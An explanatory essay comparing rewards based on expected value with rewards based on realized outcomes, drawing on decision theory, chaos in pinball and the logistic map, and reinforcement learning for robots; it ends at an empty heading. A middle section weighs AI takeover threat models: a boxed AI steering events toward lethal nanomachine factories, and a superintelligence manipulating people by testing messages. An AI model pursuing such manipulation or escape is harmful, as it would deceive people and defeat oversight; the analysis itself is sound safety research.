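# Judging an action's expected value versus predicting its realized outcome

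## Expected value, realized outcome and two ways to reward an agent

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the information available at the time. The realized outcome is what actually happens after someone takes the action. The two differ when luck affects the result, so a reckless decision can turn out better than a careful one. Anyone who learns from results, or trains a machine on them, has to account for this difference.

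The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the standard example in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial, and she has three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would have the best outcome.

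In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill value a complete cure at +100, a partial cure at +90 and John's death at −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Other writers get the same ranking with different numbers. For example, Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the safe drug 75. Better information would change the answer. On the encyclopedia's numbers, Jill should switch to B once she is more than 95% sure that B is the cure, since 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90.

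The case also shows that the action most likely to be the best one may not have the highest expected value. A has no chance of being the best drug, and B has an even chance, so someone who scored the drugs by how often each gave the best result would put A last. A comes first only when the scorer averages the sizes of the gains and losses.

Philosophers disagree about what "ought" means in cases like this. If Jill later learns that B was the cure, she could fairly say that she should have prescribed it. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, accepts this but doubts that she would admit to violating a moral obligation, and concludes that obligations depend on what people believe rather than on the facts. Others reply that "ought" has one sense tied to the facts and another tied to the evidence. On either view, expected value and realized outcome differ, because A was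 the best choice on Jill's evidence but B would have given the best result.

Feldman's objection is more worrying for anyone who wants to use expected values in practice. Some utilitarians moved from actual to expected value because nobody can know which act will turn out best, but Feldman answers that expected value is even harder to find. A real Jill could choose among at least 24,000 prescription drugs, alone or in combination, and each choice could lead to thousands of possible futures. She would need a value and a probability for each future. Feldman is right that nobody does this full calculation. People estimate the result, and their estimates can be wrong in a consistent direction.

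### Rewarding results and rewarding judgments

The same choice between results and judgments comes up in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems. A program called the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for them. Training then makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The overseer is the person, model or procedure that sets the reward by judging the agent's actions.

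An outcome-based reward depends on what happened after the action. An approval-based reward is the overseer's judgment of the action's future value, made without seeing what followed. If a program in Jill's place prescribes B and John happens to recover, it receives an outcome-based reward of +100, more than it could ever get for A. Under an approval-based reward, an overseer who has read the same literature as Jill gives 90 for A and 0 for either gamble, whatever happens to John.

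Outcome-based training still aims at good results on average, rather than lucky ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective of reinforcement learning as the *expected* sum of present and future rewards. Outcome rewards and approval rewards can therefore serve the same target. With outcome rewards, the trainer approximates the average by sampling many outcomes, whereas with approval rewards the trainer asks somebody to estimate it.

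Approval-based reward goes back to 2014, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents". Such an agent picks the action its human operator would rate most highly on reflection, as he explains in his essay *Abstract approval-direction* on the website Arbital. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit Christiano's proposals as a source for their training method and insist that the overseer judge an action "without checking what actually happens".

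That condition rules out only knowledge of what happened after the action being judged, so the overseer can still do extensive research. Farquhar and his colleagues mention prediction markets, large forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research into an action's likely consequences. An overseer can presumably also know how similar actions turned out for other people, since the medical literature that Jill reads is a record of past outcomes.

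### Where chaos enters

Variance and bias are useful for comparing the rewards. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its own average, and the standard deviation is its square root. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n. Bias is a systematic gap between an estimate's average and the truth, and more samples of the same kind do not remove it. An overseer who has read only the manufacturer's favorable trials will overrate a drug, and asking the overseer again will not reduce the error.

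Now picture an agent that meets many situations and takes many actions. Its results vary partly because some of its choices are better bets than others, and partly because any one bet can come out in different ways. The law of total variance separates these exactly:

Var(outcome) = Var(expected value given the action and situation) + average leftover variance

The leftover variance is how much outcomes still vary when the action and the described situation stay the same. Each outcome equals its expected value plus a remainder. The remainder averages zero for every action in every situation, so it is uncorrelated with the expected value. The cross term in the variance is therefore zero, and the variances of the two parts add up to the total.

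In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so nobody can predict the system's path for long. These differences are too small to appear in anyone's description of the situation, so two runs of the same action in what looks like the same situation end up in different places. The gap between them counts toward the leftover variance. The first term contains only expected values, which average over all the starting states that the description allows. However widely the paths diverge, each action in each situation still has a single expected value (so long as the average exists), and an overseer who knows it doesn't need to predict the path.

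The number can still be hard to find. Chaos can also shrink the first term. If every action leads to the same mix of results, all the actions have the same expected value, which then gives no reason to choose one over another.

The division between the two terms depends on how much the description of the situation includes. On Jill's evidence, drug B has an expected value of 0 and a leftover variance of 10,000 (a standard deviation of 100). If she learned from a laboratory test which drug was the cure, B would have an expected value of either +100 or −100 and no leftover variance. The total variance would be the same, but it would move from the second term to the first. In a chaotic system, better measurement can do this only for a short while, because predicting each further stretch of time requires a much finer measurement of the starting state.

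When an overseer's estimate sets the reward repeatedly, ignorance of a fixed fact acts as a bias. In Jill's case, suppose the overseer estimates the value of drug B at 0. If B cures some patients and kills others, at random and equally often, its results average 0 and the estimate is right. If B cures everybody but the literature has failed to establish this, its results average +100. The estimate of 0 was still sensible on the evidence, but it is too low by 100 for every patient. If Jill knows that each drug acts the same way on everyone, a single trial of B would correct the estimate, though on her evidence that trial has an even chance of killing someone.

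### How many trials a judgment is worth

For example, two actions might have expected values that differ by 1, while the outcomes of each have a standard deviation of 10. If the agent takes them equally often, the first term of the equation is 0.25 and the second is 100, so the choice of action accounts for about 0.25% of the variance in outcomes. If the outcomes follow a bell curve and someone tries each action once, the worse action has the better outcome about 47% of the time.

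With n trials of each action, each average has a variance of 100/n, and the difference between the averages has a variance of 200/n. The standard deviation of that difference, called the standard error, is √(200/n). For the true gap of 1 to equal two standard errors, √(200/n) has to be 0.5, so n has to be 800, for a total of 1,600 trials.

Even this standard is lenient, because with 800 trials of each, the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to four times in five takes roughly 1,600 trials of each. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many trials.

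An overseer who saw expected values perfectly would need to look at each action only once, but real overseers make errors. The useful comparison is therefore between an imperfect judge and a limited number of trials. The average squared error of any estimate of an action's expected value equals the estimate's squared bias plus its variance. If outcomes have standard deviation s, the mean of n independent outcomes has no bias and a variance of s²/n, so its average squared error is s²/n. An overseer who has a bias of b and gives the same verdict every time has a squared error of b². The mean becomes more accurate than the overseer once n exceeds s²/b², when its standard error falls below the size of the overseer's bias.

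With s at 10 and b at 0.5, the break-even point is 100/0.25 = 400 trials. It moves quickly as the bias changes:

| Overseer's bias (b) | Trials at which outcomes draw level (s = 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 |

Luck and chaos strengthen the case for approval by raising s, the spread of outcomes. Doubling s makes the overseer's judgment worth four times as many trials, provided b stays the same. But people may also be more likely to misjudge a chaotic system, which would raise b. If b doubles along with s, the judgment is worth the same number of trials as before.

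Overseers can be erratic as well as biased. If verdicts on the same action have variance v, a single verdict has a squared error of b² + v, and the break-even point falls to s²/(b² + v). A panel of overseers can average out this variance if their random errors are independent, but not a bias they all share.

The formula overstates how much the overseer's errors matter when the task is only to rank two actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* compare this to seeing two people from far away, when an observer may be able to tell which one is taller with little idea of either one's height. Similarly, an overseer who overrates both actions by 0.5 still ranks them correctly. The ranking can fail when the bias differs between the actions. An overseer who overrates the worse action by 0.5 and underrates the better one by 0.5 sees a tie,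 and with larger errors in the same directions, the overseer picks the wrong action every time.

In this calculation, an outcome-based reward is noisy but unbiased, so it can mislead in a single case, but its errors average out over many. Approval can save a very large number of samples, but only while the overseer's bias is small. An outcome-based reward can also be biased if the trainer measures the wrong outcome, a problem unrelated to chaos. For example, a clinic that counted every patient who never came back as cured would score John's death as a success, and data from a thousand more patients would not correct the mistake.

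### What to ask of a particular case

Three questions decide which reward will do better.

The size of any bias in the overseer's estimates matters only relative to the spread of outcomes and the number of trials available. It also matters which actions the overseer misjudges, because training favors actions that earn a high reward. An agent will therefore tend to settle on actions its overseer overrates, and an overseer who is accurate about most actions may be badly wrong about those.

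The figure of 400 trials assumes that someone can repeat the action in the same kind of situation, that luck in one trial is independent of luck in the next, and that the results arrive soon enough to be useful. A program can play a game a million times, but some actions happen only once, take decades to show their effects, or do harm each time they fail. For those actions, even a fairly biased overseer may be a better guide than averaged outcomes.

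Judging an action by its expected value assumes that the average exists and depends on things the overseer can see. A few rare extremes can account for most of an average or make it infinite, and then the sample mean is no longer the reliable estimator that the formula assumes. An action can also have effects that the overseer's picture of the world leaves out. Sometimes the overseer can see the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, describes a doctor, Harry, who is in this position. His patient has a tremor, and he can do nothing or choose between two treatments. He can't estimate how likely any result is, and a reliable senior colleague has told him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. But the worst outcome of doing nothing scores −30, against −110 and −160 for the treatments, and Smith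 finds it credible that a conscientious doctor would do nothing. Harry would then knowingly pass over the best expected value, much as Jill knowingly passes over the best outcome.

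## Pinball: an unpredictable path with a predictable average

Pinball is a useful first case because physicists can calculate both how fast a ball's path becomes unpredictable and how balls behave on average. Jeffrey Heninger made the first of these calculations in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He wanted to show that chaos limits what any intelligence can do.

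His game is simpler than real pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in an equilateral triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and has no friction, and the ball keeps its speed when it bounces. The player launches the ball and tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible. A real machine adds a slope and powered bumpers, which make the ball even harder to predict.

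### How an atom's width outgrows a disk

Two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance db apart, toward a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. A ball that arrives a distance b off center hits at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so the two angles differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ).

Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it came in, so their directions afterward differ by 2dθ. They then travel at least L before the next disk, by which time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is at most 1, the new separation is at least 2L/R times the old one. With L at 5 cm and R at 2 cm, the separation grows by a factor of at least 5 per bounce.

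If the ball's starting position is uncertain by 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply that uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if two balls start an atom's width apart, one can hit the next disk in the center while the other misses it completely. A better launcher would not help because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more tightly would make its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the game beyond 12 bounces.

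The factor of 5 is a lower bound because it ignores that the two paths are already spreading apart when they reach the next disk. *Pinball scattering*, by Eckhardt, Russberg and colleagues, gives exact formulas for the simplest repeating paths on a table like this. With Heninger's measurements, the formulas give a factor of about 6.9 per bounce for a ball going back and forth between two disks, and about 8.3 for one circling all three. At 6.9, a difference of one atom's width grows larger than the disk's radius after 10 bounces. Small outside disturbances matter too. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* describes an example from the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravity of people standing near a billiard table makes ideal balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

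The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures this growth. It is the average rate at which nearby paths separate, so that after a time t a small initial gap has grown by a factor of about e^(λt). If the gap grows fivefold at each bounce, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos*, part of a graduate textbook that opens with the same three-disk game, gives the time for which a path stays predictable as roughly

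(1/λ) × ln(size of the system / initial error)

The number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the launcher's precision. A launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimeter gives about six predictable bounces. Making it 10,000 times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only about six more.

Chaos requires both a positive Lyapunov exponent and mixing, in which paths that have separated keep folding back toward each other within a limited space. With only one or two disks, the paths would separate and never come near each other again, so their motion would not be chaotic.

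### What physicists can predict

Physicists can still calculate how long balls stay among the disks on average. If someone launches many balls at random, the fraction still in play after time t eventually shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt), where γ is the escape rate. For disks of radius 1 with centers 6 apart and a ball moving at speed 1, ChaosBook gives γ to about thirty decimal places, beginning 0.41033840….

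The method uses paths that repeat forever. Every such path is unstable, but balls that stay in play for a long time must follow one or another of them closely for a while. The growth factors of the repeating paths therefore determine how quickly the other balls escape. The growth factors of just three paths give the escape rate to three or four digits. Eckhardt and colleagues found that the results agree well with simulations of random launches. They describe averages such as the mean trapping time as "much more robust" than the angles at which individual balls leave.

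The same three paths can be worked out for Heninger's table. Once the balls have bounced a few times, about 26% of those still in play survive each further bounce, so a ball has on average 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, bounces left. An overseer could use that figure to value a ball among the disks without tracing its path. The figure barely depends on how the player launched the balls, provided the launch positions and angles were smoothly spread.

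Only about one ball in ten million would last another 12 bounces by luck. A player who could aim with atomic precision might manage 12 on purpose, so skill helps a lot until the bounces can no longer be predicted.

### Consistency and the expected score

Heninger then argues that if players cannot predict what will happen, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to ...". He is right about consistency, which depends on variance, because a shot with an unpredictable result will sometimes go badly. But unpredictability does not imply that the player's expected score is low, or that every strategy has the same expected score.

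Suppose a shot into the bumpers scores 1,000 or 5,000 points with equal probability, while a shot up a ramp always scores 2,000. The bumper shot scores less than the ramp half the time, but it averages 3,000. Over 100 independent shots, the bumpers yield about 300,000 points and the ramp yields 200,000. The standard deviation of the bumper total is 20,000. A player who takes enough bumper shots will therefore outscore the ramp quite consistently, even though the player can't predict the result of any single shot.

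Professional players mostly choose the ramp anyway. As Heninger points out, they catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic, because a ball that comes out of them may drop between the flippers, out of reach.

This can be the best strategy even for someone who cares only about the average. Suppose the ramp scores 100 points and loses the ball 2% of the time, while the bumpers score 300 on average and lose it 20% of the time. A player who always shoots for the ramp averages 50 shots and 5,000 points per ball. A player who always shoots for the bumpers averages 5 shots and 1,500 points. Halving the ramp's risk to 1% would double the ramp player's average score.

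Keeping control of the ball raises the expected score here because it gives the player more shots. An overseer who counted only the points from the next shot would wrongly choose the bumpers, because the judgment has to include everything the player can still earn afterward. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected sum of later rewards for each situation, or for each action in it. For pinball, this requires estimating how often shots at the bumpers lose the ball, which a player can do from experience without predicting any particular path.

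### Two bets on a chaotic number

The logistic map is a chaotic system simple enough to work through by hand. It turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next by the rule x′ = 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.54, then 0.99.

The map has an exact solution, which *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (Santos, Junior and colleagues, 2025) uses alongside a statistical description. If x is written as (1 − cos θ)/2, it is the position, measured along a diameter, of a point on a circle at angle θ. Each step of the map doubles the angle and any error in it. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, which *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives as the value for almost all starting points. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to fill the whole range after about 33 steps, since 2³³ is 8.6 billion.

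The circle also explains why the long-run behavior is regular. If the angle is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, then twice the angle is too, so another step leaves the distribution unchanged. In terms of x, the density is 1/(π√(x(1−x))), which is highest near 0 and 1. The density is symmetric around 1/2, so the mean is 1/2.

Santos and colleagues note that the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting point. Angle doubling is also a standard example in the lecture notes *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion* (2008), where the average along one long path equals the average over all starting points, for almost every start. One exception is a value of exactly 0.75, which stays at 0.75 forever, though the slightest error there doubles at each step until the path moves away.

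Two bets depend on the value of x after 100 steps. The proportional bet pays x, and the threshold bet pays 1 if x is above 0.75 and nothing otherwise. Everyone knows the starting value to ten decimal places, but that isn't enough to forecast x, because after 100 steps the error in the angle has wrapped around the circle more than a billion billion times. A forecast would require knowing the starting value to about thirty decimal places.

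The proportional bet is worth 0.5, the mean of the long-run distribution. The threshold bet is worth 1/3, because x is above 0.75 when the angle is between 120 and 240 degrees, which is a third of the circle. An overseer should prefer the proportional bet, and can work this out without forecasting anything.

Someone who saw only outcomes could reach the same answer, but not from one play. The threshold bet is worse on average, yet it pays more whenever x ends up above 0.75, which happens a third of the time. The payoffs have standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.47. With 50 independent plays of each bet, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.083, and the true gap of 0.167 is twice that. As in the earlier example, a more dependable result takes about twice as many plays. Chaos therefore slows learning from outcomes here, but only modestly, because the plays are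 easy to repeat and the gap is large.

The overseer's advantage depends on how far ahead the bet is. If x starts at 0.3, its value three steps later is easy to forecast. That value is 0.99, so the threshold bet pays slightly more. An overseer who still used the long-run average would ignore useful information.

### When a nudge makes all the difference

Suppose the player holds the proportional bet and can either leave the starting value alone or raise it by 10⁻¹². After 100 steps, the two starting values lead to unrelated values of x. The actual payoffs differ by about 0.41 on average, more than twice the gap in expected value between the two bets. One action will turn out better, perhaps much better, but both have an expected value of 0.5, so the overseer should be indifferent between them.

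An outcome-based reward would favor whichever action happened to win. In a physical game, that difference in reward is pure noise, because nobody can set up the same start twice and neither action would do better on average over many plays. Some philosophers argue that the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts on the distant future cancel out in much the same way.

A computer, however, can replay exactly the same start, so the nudge has the same result every time. An agent trained on outcomes could then learn which action wins. An overseer who judged both actions by the long-run distribution would miss a real difference of perhaps 0.4. The error would be the same on every replay, just as it would be for every patient if Jill's drug B in fact cures everybody.

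Chaos can also make the average hard to get right. The long-run distribution above is for a multiplier of 4. If the multiplier is really 3.83, the values from almost every start eventually settle into a repeating cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. An overseer who still believed it was 4 would always choose the proportional bet, which would be a mistake on every replay if the cycle put step 100 at 0.96.

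ChaosBook gives the example of a particle bouncing down a tilted washboard. An arbitrarily small change in the slope can make the particle miss a ridge it would otherwise have hit, and this can abruptly change its average speed. In systems with only a few moving parts, such averages may not vary smoothly with the settings. Noise from many other sources usually smooths them out. Engineers who train robot controllers in simulation face a related problem, because chaos makes their value functions jagged.

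Chaos does not harm an expected-value estimate when the overseer knows the system's rules and those rules produce a stable distribution, but it can seriously distort the estimate if the overseer is even slightly wrong about the rules.

### What chaos implies for very capable AI

Heninger's pinball game is part of a wider argument about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics. They question the common assumption that its power would be practically unlimited. If a task requires predicting a chaotic system, extra intelligence helps very little beyond some point.

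A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, it was possible to play much better than humans did, and machines have been better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, so a machine could beat people only by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table.

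AI Impacts applies this to a story people sometimes tell about dangerous AI. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, and this sets off a chain of events that ends with factories for lethal nanomachines. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, since chaos would make the next event unpredictable at some point in the chain. The objection is convincing because the remark is like the nudge of 10⁻¹². It might lead to the factories, but so might any other remark, and the AI would have no reason to prefer one over another.

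Other plans do not need such a chain. Several critics of the two essays point out that the best pinball players score highly by staying out of the chaos. One critic offers a minimal counterexample in which an agent chooses between an action that leads into total chaos and another that gives the maximum reward. The best policy is to take the reward every time, and the agent can learn this without knowing anything about the chaos. Another critic suggests that if people asked a well-behaved superintelligence for a plan, it would look for one that did not depend on unpredictable events.

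A second objection is that control can replace prediction. Fusion reactors hold plasma that would escape within milliseconds if left alone, and their control systems do this by reacting quickly rather than by being especially sophisticated. Rapid vibration can hold a pendulum upright. The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to forecast can also make it easier to steer, since small pushes have large effects.

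But this kind of control requires constant contact with the system. AI Impacts says the weather is unpredictable beyond about ten days, but that people could partly control it, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjusted the inputs daily as the errors grew. An AI that loses contact with a chaotic system loses its influence over where the system goes. Other people may also use feedback to counter the AI's influence.

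One critic adds that the argument proves too much, because chaos also limits human planning and people have still achieved a great deal. The pinball calculation does not show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding, or that no plan could get around the remaining unpredictability. Both would have to be shown to establish that a superintelligence could not do far more than humans have.

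The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They worry about systems whose statistics themselves change unpredictably, or that can settle into several different patterns depending on how they start. AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where people rely on rules of thumb, and that humans helped by narrow AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this conclusion unlikely, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

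The remaining disagreement is about how much of what matters depends on exact paths. AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time for chaos in neurons is typically less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. It infers that a superintelligence could not manipulate people by simulating them and picking the message with the best result. Chaos does rule out planning a particular person's every reply in advance. But a persuader may need to know only which of two messages works better on average, and can learn that by trying both on many people, much as 50 plays of each bet are enough to tell the bets apart. Whether human behavior has averages stable enough for this is an empirical question that can't be settled from a Lyapunov exponent for neurons.

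## Robot controllers trained in chaotic simulations

Engineers usually train walking robots in simulation, where a fall does no damage. These simulations are often chaotic, because a foot that lands slightly earlier or later changes every step that follows. Robot training is therefore a good test of whether a program can learn an action's expected value from unpredictable results.

The robot's controller follows a policy, a rule that turns the robot's state (such as its joint angles and speeds) into an action (such as motor torques). The policy is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable parameters. The simulator gives a reward at each step, for example for moving forward, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Trainers commonly multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward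 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

### Weighting actions by results or by estimates

A policy gradient method lets the policy act with some randomness, then changes the parameters to make the better actions more likely. It moves them in the direction

average of Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the parameters raises this probability fastest. The weight Ψₜ measures how good the action was. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several weights that give the same average direction, including the return that followed the action and the action's expected return, Q(s, a).

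Q is defined as the average return for a given state and action, and ∇ log π depends only on that state and action. Replacing each return with Q therefore removes the scatter of returns around Q without changing the average gradient.

For example, suppose a robot chooses between a long and a short stride with equal probability. Relative to the robot's usual return, the long stride is worth +0.5 on average and the short one −0.5, and the returns from each have a standard deviation of 10. If a single parameter controls the choice, ∇ log π can be +½ for the long stride and −½ for the short one. Multiplying ∇ log π by the true expected value gives 0.25 on every trial, which pushes the robot toward the long stride. Multiplying it by the realized return also gives 0.25 on average, but with a standard deviation of 5. The robot needs 1,600 trials for that average to be twice its standard error.

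Nobody knows Q, so the trainer has to estimate it with a learned value function. If that function wrongly rates the short stride +0.5 and the long one −0.5, every trial gives −0.25 and the robot learns the worse stride, however long it trains. This is why Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance.

The method adds up the real rewards for a while and then uses the value function to estimate the rest. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how quickly it shifts to the estimate. At λ = 1 the method uses the whole realized return, and at λ = 0 it uses one real reward followed by the estimate. For a simulated four-legged robot, the best results came with γ at 0.995 and λ at 0.96. These settings give most of the weight to about 22 steps, or roughly a fifth of a second of simulated time, and rely on the value function for later effects. Using the estimate after a single step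 caused too much bias and performed poorly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common choice for λ.

A value function serves much the same purpose as an overseer who judges actions by their expected value. But it is trained on the results of earlier actions, so it is useful only if it can learn an average from noisy results.

### How noisy returns teach an average

They can, if the trainer fits the value function by squared error. Suppose that a robot in some state has a return G, and the value function predicts v. The average squared error is then

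E[(G − v)²] = Var(G) + (E[G] − v)²

The prediction cannot change Var(G). The error is therefore smallest when v equals E[G], the expected return, however large the variance is.

If the robot earns a return of 0 half the time because it falls, and 100 otherwise, a prediction of 50 has an average squared error of 2,500. A prediction of 100 is right half the time, but its average squared error is 5,000. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean, 50, even though the robot never earns that return. Fitting by absolute error would give the median instead, which can be very different from the mean.

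A plain average of many independent returns from the same state also estimates the state's expected return, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives from the law of large numbers.

A robot almost never visits the same state twice, so its value function has to pool the returns from similar states. Pooling is efficient, but it adds bias if the network fits the returns poorly. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) found that value functions for complicated tasks often failed to fit the data in the few rounds of training that an earlier method allowed. Its method instead trains the value function until the error stops improving, for up to 64 rounds. According to *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026), a value estimate is worth using when its error varies less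 than the part of the return it replaces.

### Smooth averages and exploding gradients

Policy gradients of this kind use only the returns. If the simulator's equations are differentiable, a program can also calculate exactly how a tiny change in the parameters would change the return from one simulated path. Averaging these single-path slopes over many paths should give the slope of the average return. This method seems better because it uses more information.

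Chaos can make single-path slopes useless for estimating the slope of the average outcome. A path's slope contains a product with one factor for each step, so it grows exponentially when nearby paths separate. In the logistic map from the previous section, each step doubles an angle. After 20 steps, the slope of x with respect to the starting angle can be as large as 524,288, positive or negative. If the starting angles are spread evenly around the circle, the average x is always 1/2, so its true slope is zero. A typical single-path slope is about 370,000, so it would take about 140 billion paths to reduce the standard error to 1.

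Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, studied a standard control task in which a cart moves back and forth to swing a pole upright and then balance it. They simulated 1,000 paths with a learned model of the cart and varied the policy's parameters along one line. The average return changed smoothly along the line, but the variance of the slopes computed from single paths was about 400,000 times as large at one end as at the other. They estimated that an accurate gradient at the high-variance end would take about 400 million paths.

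A slope computed from returns alone stayed accurate in the same region. It also agreed with a rougher check, in which Parmas and colleagues changed the parameters by a larger amount and measured how much the average changed. They concluded that the true objective was smooth and that the problem came from how its slope was calculated.

They then trained controllers 100 times with each method, using 300 simulated paths at a time. The combined method in the table gives more weight to whichever slope has less variance. The figures are for a version of the task where only one direction of swinging the pole is correct.

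| Variance of the sensor noise (1 = standard) | Success with single-path slopes | Success with slopes from returns | Success with both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| 1 | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| 9 | 44% | 86% | 83% |
| 16 | 11% | 45% | 40% |

Slopes from returns did worst relative to the other methods when there was almost no noise, because comparing the returns of nearly identical paths gives little information about which way to change the policy. Parmas and colleagues fixed much of this problem by adding noise on purpose. When they multiplied the variance of the noise in the model's predictions by 100, the combined method's success rate at the lowest noise level rose from 82% to 96%. Single-path slopes did better than slopes from returns on a unicycle-balancing task, succeeding 80% of the time against 47%, while the combination succeeded 94%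 of the time.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With the random numbers fixed, the loss (a score that training is meant to lower) became more jagged as the simulation ran for more steps. Averaging over many sets of random numbers made the loss much smoother, but the variance of the single-path gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

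No settings produced a useful policy when the robot was trained by calculating slopes through all 400 steps of a run. Cutting the calculation into short pieces kept the slopes from exploding, but training then ignored the longer-term effects of actions, and the robot learned to lunge a small distance and stay on its feet. Only a narrow range of medium-length pieces taught it to walk. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that uses returns and a learned value function, easily outperformed all of these attempts.

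Later work keeps some of the extra information. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) calculates slopes over short stretches and uses a learned value function for everything afterward. According to *DiffContact* (2026), engineers widely train controllers for legged robots with policy gradients that need no slopes from the simulator, and these controllers have made real robots walk. Recent methods that use the simulator's slopes for walking change the equations they differentiate, for example by softening the contact between foot and ground.

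### When the objective itself is jagged

In these experiments, the average was smooth and only the slopes of single paths were erratic. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that without noise, the objective itself can be so jagged that it has no slope to estimate.

In this analysis, the robot's policy and physics have no randomness, and its return is the sum of its discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. A small initial gap δ between two paths grows to about δe^(λt) after t steps, where λ here is the Lyapunov exponent. With discount factor γ, the gap's effect on the return at step t is about δ(γe^λ)ᵗ. If γe^λ is below 1, these effects add up to a finite multiple of δ, so a small change in the starting state makes a proportionally small change in the return. If γe^λ is above 1, the effects grow until the paths are as far apart as the system allows.

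If the gap doubles at every step, the discount factor must be below 1/2 to keep the return smooth. A typical discount factor is 0.99, which allows growth of only about 1% per step. At the doubling rate, a gap of 10⁻¹² grows to the size of the system in about 40 steps, when rewards still have 67% of their full weight.

The logistic map shows that the limit of 1/2 is exact. If the reward at each step is x, the discounted return is a constant minus half the sum of γᵗ cos(2ᵗθ), where θ is the starting angle. This sum is a Weierstrass function, and G. H. Hardy proved in 1916 that it has no finite slope at any point when γ is at least 1/2.

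For the general case, Wang and colleagues prove that changing the start or the policy's parameters by δ changes the return by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ. When α is below 1, this bound allows slopes that grow without limit as δ shrinks, but it doesn't guarantee them. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere gives a flat objective however chaotic the robot is. If the physics is smooth, the objective is smooth over any finite number of steps, though it may still be far too steep to be useful.

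Their experiments fit the theory. The objective for a single pendulum, which is not chaotic, was smooth at a discount factor of 0.9. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at about 0.43 with the same discount factor. The objective for a one-legged hopping robot was almost a straight line at a discount factor of 0.8 and completely jagged at 0.99.

An overseer would have no advantage over the training program here. If someone knows the exact state and nothing is random, only one outcome is possible, so the expected value equals the realized outcome. Judging an action then requires predicting its exact path.

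### Two bounds from 2026

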